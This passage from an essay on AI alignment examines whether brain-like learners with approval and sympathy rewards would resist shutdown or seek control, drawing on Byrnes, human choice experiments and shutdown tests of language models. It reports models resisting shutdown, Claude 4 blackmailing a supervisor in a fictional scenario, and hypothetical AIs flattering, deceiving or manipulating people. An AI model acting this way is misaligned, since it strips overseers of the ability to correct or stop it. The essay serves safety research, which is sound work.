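| Other people, half the time | 0.7 | 7 | Resist |
| The robot itself, all the time | 0.4 | 4 | Accept |

Other people's disapproval would be enough only if they noticed more than five-sixths of the time, whereas an agent that judges itself always notices. This is the main reason to think humanlike pride could do something supervision can't.

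However, self-disapproval has to last to make the robot accept. If the robot's discomfort shrinks by a fifth at each step, as guilt often fades, it totals about 2.1 instead of 6. Carrying on is then worth about 7.9, so the robot resists and gets used to the discomfort. Patience also weakens the effect. At γ = 0.9, a steady discomfort of more than 0.5 per step is enough to make the robot accept. At γ = 0.99, it would have to be above 0.95, leaving the robot almost no net reward after defying its owner.

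The feeling also doesn't stop immediately when people are certain that nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately stop the anxiety. A secret betrayal resembles earlier ones that people discovered, and he thinks this makes people at least slightly reluctant to break a norm in secret. He also lists reasons to expect them to break it when they are confident of getting away with it.

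### How control becomes useful again

An agent that wants approval can try to deserve it, but it can also flatter people, claim credit for other people's work, or pretend not to have noticed problems. Byrnes lists all three among the effects of Approval Reward in humans.

Approval Reward can also lead to positions of power. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive to lead others. He thinks they gain the ability to lead because of two other drives, one to feel liked and admired and one to feel feared. So a learner with no innate desire for autonomy or dominance could still come to want to be in charge. Its designers could leave out the drive to feel feared, but the drive to feel admired is part of Approval Reward.

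Power also lets an agent choose who judges it. Byrnes observes that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers, partly because flattery is pleasant and partly because subordinates badly want approval from someone important. If the robot in the shutdown example refused and took three steps to find a circle of admirers, it would lose only about 1.6 to disapproval (0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486), while carrying on would be worth about 8.4. Wanting people to give their approval freely doesn't rule this out, because the robot wouldn't have to force anyone and its admirers might be sincere.

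Byrnes worries that a far more capable AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people, or alter their brains so that they could admire it more than any human can now. It could also shift social norms so gradually that no single step looked wrong. He has also argued, in reply to his own worry, that an AI that cared about its own conduct might notice that it was doing this and disapprove. He therefore treats the problem as a possible failure of the design, not an inevitable one.

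Sympathy can lead to control for a different reason. It rewards the learner when people feel good, whether or not they chose what made them feel that way. Byrnes thinks that a capable AI driven by sympathy alone might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip, and control over people would help it do that. Few people secretly medicate their unhappy friends, which he attributes to Approval Reward. He reasons that a very strong reward for sympathy would overwhelm everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should work, though he doesn't know what it is.

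These worries depend on how much a capable agent's behavior comes from preferences about the future. One reader was offended that Byrnes treated ruthlessness as the normal state of an intelligent mind and kindness as what needs explaining. Byrnes replied that an AI able to build a company over several years must have some way to find actions that work. One way is to want certain outcomes and search for whatever brings them about. He argued that such an agent is ruthless unless its designers do something to prevent it. Another way is to imitate people, which he thinks is where language models get most of their abilities.

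The reader answered that the only human-level minds we know are mostly sociable, and that understanding people may be hard to separate from caring about them. Byrnes pointed to sociopaths, and to torturers, whose work depends on knowing that their victims have feelings. These examples are good evidence that a mind can understand people without caring about them. They are much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in a learner whose designers had tried to include both.

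### Whether learning requires a drive for control

This learner has no innate drive for autonomy, and some people doubt that anyone could build it that way. In a forum exchange with Byrnes, another participant argued that the brain's main learning system already includes a drive for *empowerment*. Technically, an agent's empowerment is the mutual information between its actions and the future state of the world, which measures how much its choice of action determines what happens next.

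If a robot has four buttons and each leads to a different room, it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same room, it has none. It also has none once it is off, so a robot with a drive for empowerment would have a direct incentive to avoid permanent shutdown. We can predict this without a theorem about other goals. The robot would also have an incentive to enter Thorstad's Dreamland, where eighteen dream states, all within one step of one another, would give it about 4.2 bits even if the dreams served no other purpose.

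The participant's main argument was that rewards are rare in the real world, so a learner needs a motive that works everywhere. Hunger and thirst don't work because they go away once satisfied. Empowerment would explain why children play and why people quickly learn the value of money. It might also explain the fear of death, since nobody is born with a concept of death, but a learner that wants influence would soon see why death is bad. On this view, people want status because it is influence over other people. The participant agreed that the drive would be completely unsafe by itself and wanted to combine it with altruism.

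Byrnes thought that, besides curiosity, a powerful learner would need an innate tendency to pay attention to people, because a purely curious agent might spend forever working out abstract patterns in its head. But he argued that an agent with curiosity, or almost any other drive, can discover for itself that control is useful. He thought the desire for status leads people to want control more than the desire for control leads them to want status. As evidence for separate social instincts, he mentioned people who take revenge even when it ruins everything else they want. He also noted that social drives vary enormously between equally competent people.

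The participant conceded that in some experiments with Atari games and Minecraft, measures of information gain fitted human behavior better than empowerment did, though this may have depended on how the researchers approximated empowerment. This slightly favors Byrnes's position, but neither he nor the participant settled the matter with data.

They agreed that a capable learner will probably come to value control. If the drive for control is innate, it will operate even where control serves no other purpose, and designers may be unable to remove it without impairing the learner's ability to learn. If the learner discovers the value of control through experience, it will want control only where control helps, and its other values can outweigh that desire.

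### Plans that people do not consider

The case against a return to power-seeking starts from how norms work in people. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. These mechanisms seem to have many of the features of fast, automatic thinking. If so, a norm may rule out a plan before the person compares what different plans would achieve.

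This differs from adding a penalty. Suppose a robot knows ten ways to avoid being switched off. Three rely on open persuasion and are worth 4, 5 and 6, and seven rely on deception and are worth from 7 to 13. If deception carries a penalty of 5, the robot will choose the deception worth 13, because the remaining 8 is still more than 6. If the robot never considers deceptive plans, it will choose the persuasion worth 6, even if a thousand better deceptions are available.

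Approval may also limit which long-term plans get started. An 18-year-old who decides to become a doctor has never been rewarded for being one. Byrnes thinks the student almost always goes to chemistry class today for immediate approval, real or imagined. He notes that people are suspicious of long plans whose first step earns no admiration, such as "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. Many people assume that anyone who says they are doing this just wants the money. A learner that relied on immediate approval in this way would be unlikely to begin a ten-year scheme for escaping human control if the first step made it ashamed.

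He estimates that roughly 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. A society can therefore rely on police and judges, even though they could often get away with corruption, because there are enough honest people to deal with the others. The figure is a rough guess, but the point about institutions doesn't depend on the exact number.

What the norms forbid depends on whom the learner admires. Byrnes points out that most people in history have accepted slavery and massacres. Norms can also encourage ambition. He says a good way to make people pursue their goals more forcefully is to show them that others will approve. A learner whose idols were conquerors would get approval for the first step of a conquest.

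Another reader argued that people are ruthless power-seekers, and that we don't notice because effective power-seeking among humans usually looks like good behavior. Byrnes replied that people have given their lives for others and taken trouble to comfort relatives in their last minutes, when they could gain nothing from it. He added that a ruthless power-seeker wouldn't watch television. The examples of sacrifice are hard to explain as strategy. But most of the time, people who live among equals would behave similarly whether they were decent or self-interested, because those equals can retaliate. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know how people behave when retaliation is impossible.

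### Whether pride would survive in a more capable AI

A capable AI might well be in that position. Byrnes has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AI even if programmers worked out how to implement it, though he says he has no proof.

One danger is that the AI could change the judge in its own head. A reader of *6 reasons* suggested that people find it hard to cheat their sense of approval because they can't edit their minds, whereas an AI might be able to. Another reader reported cheating theirs without such editing, by deliberately replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character, and began to feel proud of selfish acts. This is only one anecdote, but Byrnes's account would predict it, since pride depends on whom a person admires.

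Byrnes also expects self-reflection to change an AI with Approval Reward more than an AI without it. Like a person, the AI could act on the desires it is proud of to resist its other urges, but it would have better tools than people have for removing those urges. This could make an AI that is proud of its honesty more reliable, but one that has come to admire cunning might remove its reluctance to lie.

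The AI may also become too capable for anyone to catch. Byrnes, who considers himself unusually scrupulous about honesty, wrote in 2026 that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. That picture requires some chance, however small, of getting caught. A far more capable AI could find deceptions that it knew nobody would discover. Its discomfort about lying might then fade, because the brain unlearns reactions that nothing confirms. In the shutdown example, the robot's self-disapproval of 0.6 per step was enough to make it accept shutdown. If that self-disapproval fell by a tenth after each undiscovered lie, it would be down to 0.49 after two lies, and the robot would resist.

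Byrnes then argued against himself, pointing out that people can care about how they would look to a cartoon character or to Jesus, whom they have no way of manipulating. He also noticed that he hates the idea of getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right. He seems to be protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct more than anyone's opinion of him. He concluded that motives like this can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. Designers could keep the AI's reactions from fading by stopping them from updating, but he thinks that this by itself leads to phobias and risk aversion, not kindness.

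A more optimistic reader suggested that a clever AI might not need the innate reward, because it could work out by reasoning that doing what the community approves of is usually sensible in an unpredictable world. Byrnes replied that he had a rule of wearing boots in the snow, but as he grew older he came to understand the reason for it, and now he sometimes leaves the boots at home. Likewise, an AI that understood why approval was useful would stop seeking it in situations where it wasn't useful.

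If an AI can copy itself, the effect of Approval Reward depends on whether it cares more about people's approval or its copies'. Another reader pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their choice of lunch, and that a capable AI might regard human opinions the same way. Byrnes notes that AIs could reproduce by making identical adult copies of themselves, which makes the evolution of kindness in mammals a poor guide to what they would do. An AI with thousands of copies would have companions that think as fast as it does and share its tastes. If it cared more about their approval than people's, Approval Reward would make it loyal to them, and it could come to take pride in resisting shutdown. Byrnes said he had no idea whether AIs that developed social instincts by living among other AIs would extend those instincts to people.

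The reward could also teach the AI to seem honest rather than be honest, long before it outgrew the people around it. People approve of what an AI has done when it comes across well, whether or not it was honest, so Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty. He would rather start with an innate dislike of being confused, which might grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it, as he believes it did in his own case. His favorite plan is to build an AI of this kind that would study the dangers of superintelligence and talk to people about their options, though he expects the plan to fail.

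## Evidence from people and from trained AI systems

Nobody has built a brain-like AI with social rewards, but people already fit most of that description. They have limited time to think, and they learn from a largely fixed set of innate rewards that includes sympathy and approval. If learners like this tend to keep their options open, people's behavior should show it. However, evolution may also have given people a desire for freedom itself, which the AI in question would lack, so people might keep their options open for that reason instead.

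### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors and a fixed number of clicks. Clicking on a door opened the room behind it, and each click inside paid a few cents, drawn at random. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, every click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width, so a door vanished for good if the player ignored it for 15 clicks. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

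In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and every room paid 3¢ a click on average. The best plan was to pick any room, stay there and let the other two doors vanish. People whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for people whose doors couldn't. The first group gave up 14% of what they could have earned, and the second group 8%.

These players didn't know that the rooms paid the same on average, so some of the switching was sensible. In a second experiment, with 105 people, Shin and Ariely let some players practise first and told others that the three averages were identical. Both groups switched less than uninformed players, but there was no sign that the information weakened the effect of the threat. A third experiment, with 86 people, charged some players 3¢ for every switch on top of the lost click. Threatened players still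 switched 13.3 times on average, against 5.4 for the others. The paper describes the fee as doubling the cost of switching, but it also lists the average payoff in this experiment as 10¢ a click, which would mean the fee raised the cost by only 30%.

An optimal agent playing for money would have let the doors close. This is consistent with the theorems, which hold for most reward functions but not necessarily for the particular one the players had. The players kept options open after it stopped helping them, and the theorems don't explain why.

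The fourth experiment, with 91 people, was designed to find the reason. The rooms now paid 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢ on average. Some players could press a button that brought back a vanished door and took them straight into the room.

| What happened to unused doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They never vanished | 6.1 |
| They vanished, but the player could restore them free | 10.4 |
| They vanished, and restoring one cost 6¢ | 13.0 |
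| They vanished, and restoring one cost 30¢ | 12.1 |
| They vanished for good | 12.8 |

Players who could restore vanished doors for free lost no options when a door vanished, yet they switched doors much more than players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely concluded that people dislike the disappearance itself more than they value flexibility. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest desire for flexibility as well. But if the conclusion is right, much of this behavior comes from how people feel about losses, and a learner with sympathy and approval rewards might not feel the same way about them.

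People seem more sensible in later versions of the game. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms paid the same on average and unused doors vanished, players typically still had four to six doors at the end. When some rooms paid five times as much as others, they kept only one to three. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) replaced the rooms with slot machines in three casinos, and 63 students were told a different rumor about each casino. In the casino where payoffs were said to hold steady, the threat of closing rooms raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had a much larger effect where each machine was said to pay less the longer someone used it, which would make alternatives more valuable. Payoffs actually held steady in all three casinos, so only the students'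 expectations differed. People apparently keep more options open when they expect those options to be useful, but still keep a few more than they need.

### Liking the chance to choose

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) tested whether people enjoy having a choice at all. They showed people cues that signaled whether they would be able to choose on the next step, and scanned their brains as they waited. People liked the cues that signaled a choice more than the others. These cues also raised activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward and motivation. In a follow-up, *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses*, people again preferred the choice cues when they could win money, but showed no overall preference when they could lose it. This suggests that the appeal of choice depends on what it can lead to.

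A more demanding test offers people a choice they know is useless. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, let people decide on each trial whether to pick one of two images themselves or accept a third image, which the computer always picked. Each image paid out with a fixed probability, which people learned in advance. The computer's image was always as good as the better of the other two. The 58 participants still chose to pick for themselves in 64% of trials.

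In one version, the computer's image and one of the other two always gave a reward, and the third never did. People still picked for themselves 66% of the time, even though this could not improve their chance of winning and could lead to mistakes. They won on 98.9% of these trials rather than all of them, because they made a few mistakes.

Munuera and colleagues then measured how much reward another 36 people would give up for this freedom, by making the computer's image pay more often than the best image they could pick.

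| How often the computer's image paid | How often the best alternative paid | Trials in which people picked for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 75% | 49% |
| 95% | 75% | 39% |

The researchers estimated that people would be indifferent between choosing for themselves and letting the computer choose if the computer's image paid out 88% of the time, so people would give up about one win in seven to keep the choice. Mistaken beliefs about the payout rates don't explain this preference, because people judged the rates about equally well whether they or the computer had picked the image.

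### A game with no prize

Both kinds of experiment use small sums of money and a handful of options. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied a setting closer to ordinary life, with many options and no payment. They analyzed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game that starts with water, fire, earth and air. Players combine two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. For example, fire and earth make lava, which combines with sea to make primordial soup.

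The researchers called an element more empowering if it could lead to more new elements. "Human" can lead to 83 and "alien" to only one. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it was empowering, a pattern that did not appear in simulated random play. They were also more likely to keep playing if their recent discoveries were empowering. When the researchers controlled for this, recent success itself made people slightly more likely to stop. The effect of empowerment disappeared in a version of the game where the elements had no recognizable meanings, so players couldn't guess what an element might lead to.

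This is good evidence that people look for things that open up further possibilities, but weaker evidence that they value possibilities for their own sake. The only visible progress in the game is making new elements, so an element with 83 uses is also the best means of making progress. Someone who just wanted to see as many elements as possible would play in much the same way. The version without meanings doesn't separate the two motives, because players with either motive need some idea of which elements are empowering before they can pursue them.

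No one is worse off when a player makes a human in the game, so we can't learn from it how people would weigh having more options against someone else's trust or safety.

### Where the taste could come from

People in these experiments may be born with a taste for choice, may reason that options are useful, or may have learned to like choice because it has usually been useful in the past. *On the origin of the reward function* describes how this learning happens. Something neutral that repeatedly comes before a reward acquires value of its own, and then counts as a reward in later decisions. People presumably learn to like money this way. A child who mostly gets nicer things when allowed to choose could likewise come to like choosing. Activity in the ventral striatum can't show which explanation is right, because it may respond to acquired rewards as well as innate ones.

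The explanations make different predictions, but only in some situations.

| Would people prefer to choose... | If they reason that options are useful | If the taste is innate | If they learned the taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| when the options might differ in value? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| when they know the extra option is worthless? | No | Yes | Yes |
| before choosing has ever been useful to them? | No | Yes | No |
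| after choosing has made things worse for years? | No | Yes | Less and less |

The door game and Little Alchemy mostly belong in the first row. Munuera and colleagues' version in which payoffs were certain belongs in the second, and it is evidence that reasoning about usefulness can't be the whole explanation. No experiment on adults can belong in the third row, because every adult has spent decades making useful choices. Rats, pigeons and monkeys also prefer to choose, which suggests an old mechanism, but laboratory animals may also have learned the preference from past experience.

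There is some evidence that experience matters. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in which young primates either controlled when they received treats or got them regardless of what they did. Those with control later coped more actively with stress, explored more and were less anxious. The review also cites a finding that people prefer choice more strongly when the results of their options differ more. In a third experiment, Munuera and colleagues weakened the link between what people chose and what they got. People became less keen to choose after a trial in which the computer had picked for them, but were still very willing to choose after a trial in which they had chosen themselves. People's preference for choice seems to adjust to how useful choosing is, though slowly and incompletely.

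The taste may instead be a side effect of how the brain learns. Brown University (2014) describes a study by Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank, who were investigating how the brain strengthens only the circuits responsible for a good outcome. They proposed that one part of the brain detects when a person has selected an action and then amplifies the dopamine signal from any unexpected reward. People would then learn more from rewards they chose than from identical rewards they were simply given.

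In a test of this, 80 people learned how often various Japanese characters won or lost a point. They could choose some characters, and the computer gave them others with the same odds. Afterwards, they preferred rewarding characters they had chosen to equally rewarding ones they had been given. They showed no such preference among unrewarding characters, as the theory predicted. The pattern also varied with a gene that affects how strongly cells in the striatum respond to dopamine.

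In a simple version of this idea, a learner moves its estimate of an option's value 10% of the way towards each result, or 15% after a good result from an option it chose. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner's estimate settles around 0.5 if it is given the option and 0.6 if it chooses the option itself. If the option always pays 1, both estimates approach 1 and the difference gradually disappears. People in Munuera and colleagues' experiment still preferred to choose when the reward was certain, so amplified learning probably doesn't fully explain the preference either.

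Byrnes's designers would leave a taste for autonomy out of the reward function. The learner would then lack the innate taste, but it could still reason that options are useful and learn to like having them. If the taste is a side effect of dopamine learning, anyone who copied the brain's learning algorithm closely enough would copy the taste too. We can't learn from the human experiments how strong it would be without the innate part. But they do suggest that specifying no innate drive for autonomy is different from specifying no liking for it, and that designers directly control only the innate drive.

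### People who give up control

People like having a choice, but most will give it up for a large enough reward. When the computer's image gave a reward 95% of the time, participants gave up their freedom to choose in 61% of trials. People give up much more outside the laboratory. Monks and nuns take vows of obedience, and people with gambling problems ask casinos to ban them. George Washington left office after two terms when he could probably have won a third. Living donors give kidneys to strangers, and some patients refuse treatment that would prolong their lives.

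People's usual reluctance to die comes from more than calculating that survival serves their goals. They also have innate reactions to pain and suffocation, and fears that no designer would need to copy. Their reluctance is therefore poor evidence about a learner without those reactions. Cases where people accept death for someone else's sake are better evidence, because those people act despite such reactions. These cases show that brain-like learners can come to value something more than staying alive.

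Such examples don't show how often that happens, or what people would do if they could take control of everything without risk. Hardly anyone has been in that position. Most people who get close to it competed hard for power, so the many dictators who stay until they die or are removed are mainly evidence about ambitious people. An AI that never wanted power might become powerful because its developers kept improving it. Hereditary monarchs may be a better comparison. Some have abdicated, but most kept their crowns, although their families and courts also told them it was their duty.

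People also differ a great deal in how much they value having options. Munuera and colleagues estimated from their models that 28% of their participants worried about the worst result a free choice could bring, and these people wanted choice less as the risk increased. In Ejova and colleagues' experiment, eight people had nine equally good doors that never vanished. Six settled on one without much trouble, and the other two kept exploring for all 300 clicks. The desire for power over other people seems to vary at least as much, since some people organize their careers around it and most never stand for any office.

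All these people presumably have similar learning algorithms and broadly similar innate rewards, so we could not predict which of them an AI would resemble just from knowing that it had humanlike social rewards. Designers could try to copy a person who has little interest in power, but they would need to know which differences in rewards and upbringing made that person that way.

### Agents trained from scratch

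Researchers can leave an innate taste for control out of an artificial agent, but not out of a child. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2026) comes close to the experiment we would want. It compares adults, children aged 8 to 12 and reinforcement learning agents in Crafter, a simple survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. People played for up to 20 minutes with no score or stated objective.

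One group of agents got a reward for reaching milestones, such as making a pickaxe. Another got a reward for reaching a wide variety of states, and a third for unfamiliar experiences. No agent got a reward for control. Each group had 13 agents, each trained for a million steps.

The researchers then measured how much each player's actions determined what happened next, which is the definition of empowerment Byrnes debated with the forum participant. Adults scored higher than all the trained agents, but the agents rewarded for unfamiliar experiences scored higher than the children. A form of curiosity was therefore enough to produce a good deal of control without any preference for control itself, as Byrnes expected.

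The measure adds up empowerment over all the situations a player has tried, so a high score partly reflects varied experience and doesn't show that an agent would sacrifice anything to keep control. People also brought prior knowledge to the game, such as that wood is useful for making things. Among adults, higher empowerment correlated with better exploration, but so did the other two measures, so we can't tell from the study which of the three people were pursuing.

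Like the learner, these agents have known rewards that don't include autonomy, and they have read nothing about death or freedom. But they have no social rewards, and Crafter contains nobody whose trust they could lose. Death in Crafter erases a player's progress, so any player who wants to explore has a reason to survive, but nobody asked the agents to stop. A useful next experiment would add a second player who can end the game with a switch, reward the agent when that player is pleased, and test whether the agent learns to keep that player away from the switch.

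### Language models and shutdown

According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive test of whether language models resist shutdown is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. A model fetched each new problem by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

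The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over literally everything else reduced it to 2%.

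Thorstad doesn't find the initial rates surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown was anything but an interruption. This is fair, but it doesn't count against instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown because it has a task to finish. The more important question is whether the models were protecting their ability to finish the task or had given one instruction more weight than another.

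Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, favor confusion about instructions as the explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown. As Thorstad reports, the resistance disappeared when they told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which they could do by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This should have increased resistance in an agent that valued its own survival, but an agent that only wanted the problems solved might have welcomed a better replacement. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a wish to survive than against pursuit of the task.

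In a fictional scenario from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown, behavior that is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that we can learn much from such tests about situations in which resistance would be catastrophic. He notes that the math test involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance after the instructions were clarified came from a single model. *The Veto Variable*, which expresses much more concern about shutdown, also leaves open whether leading models represent being switched off as a disadvantage.

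Language models resemble brain-like learners less than their fluent talk about feelings suggests. They first learn to predict a huge amount of human text, which includes people pleading for their lives and fictional computers refusing to be switched off, so a model that blackmails a supervisor may be continuing a familiar kind of story rather than pursuing a goal. Later training rewards the model for useful answers and completed tasks, but the model has no steering subsystem that makes a friend's suffering unpleasant.

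A brain-like learner that grew up among people would also hear such stories, but it would not be trained to continue them, and its rewards would determine how it interpreted them. The shutdown tests are therefore weak evidence about what the learner would want. They do show that a system trained on human culture can sometimes act as if it had an innate fear of death without having one.

### Whether training teaches an agent to please its judge

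For a learner that depends on approval, it matters a great deal whether training makes it want what its judges approve of or the approval itself. The shutdown tests can't distinguish these motives, because a model that wanted only to please its judge and a model that wanted to do as people asked would presumably both switch off once it was clear that the judge wanted that.

Turner argued that reward doesn't usually become an agent's goal, but his argument allows exceptions, and longer training might push an agent towards wanting to please its judge. Approval Reward relies on an imagined judge, which would give a social learner some protection. But real people would still supply much of its approval, and it could learn to fool them.

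The variety of an agent's training may also matter, because it affects which habits are reinforced most often. Suppose an agent has 1,000 successful episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, that trick can be reinforced only ten times, while a habit that helps everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

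A learner growing up in a household would be trained in extremely varied situations. Keeping options open helps in many of them, so it could become a general habit. This is one way the learner could acquire a taste for keeping options open that its designers left out. Working out what people want to see would help in even more situations. Honesty could also become a general habit if it helped nearly everywhere, but that would depend on how often the people in the household could tell when the learner was lying.
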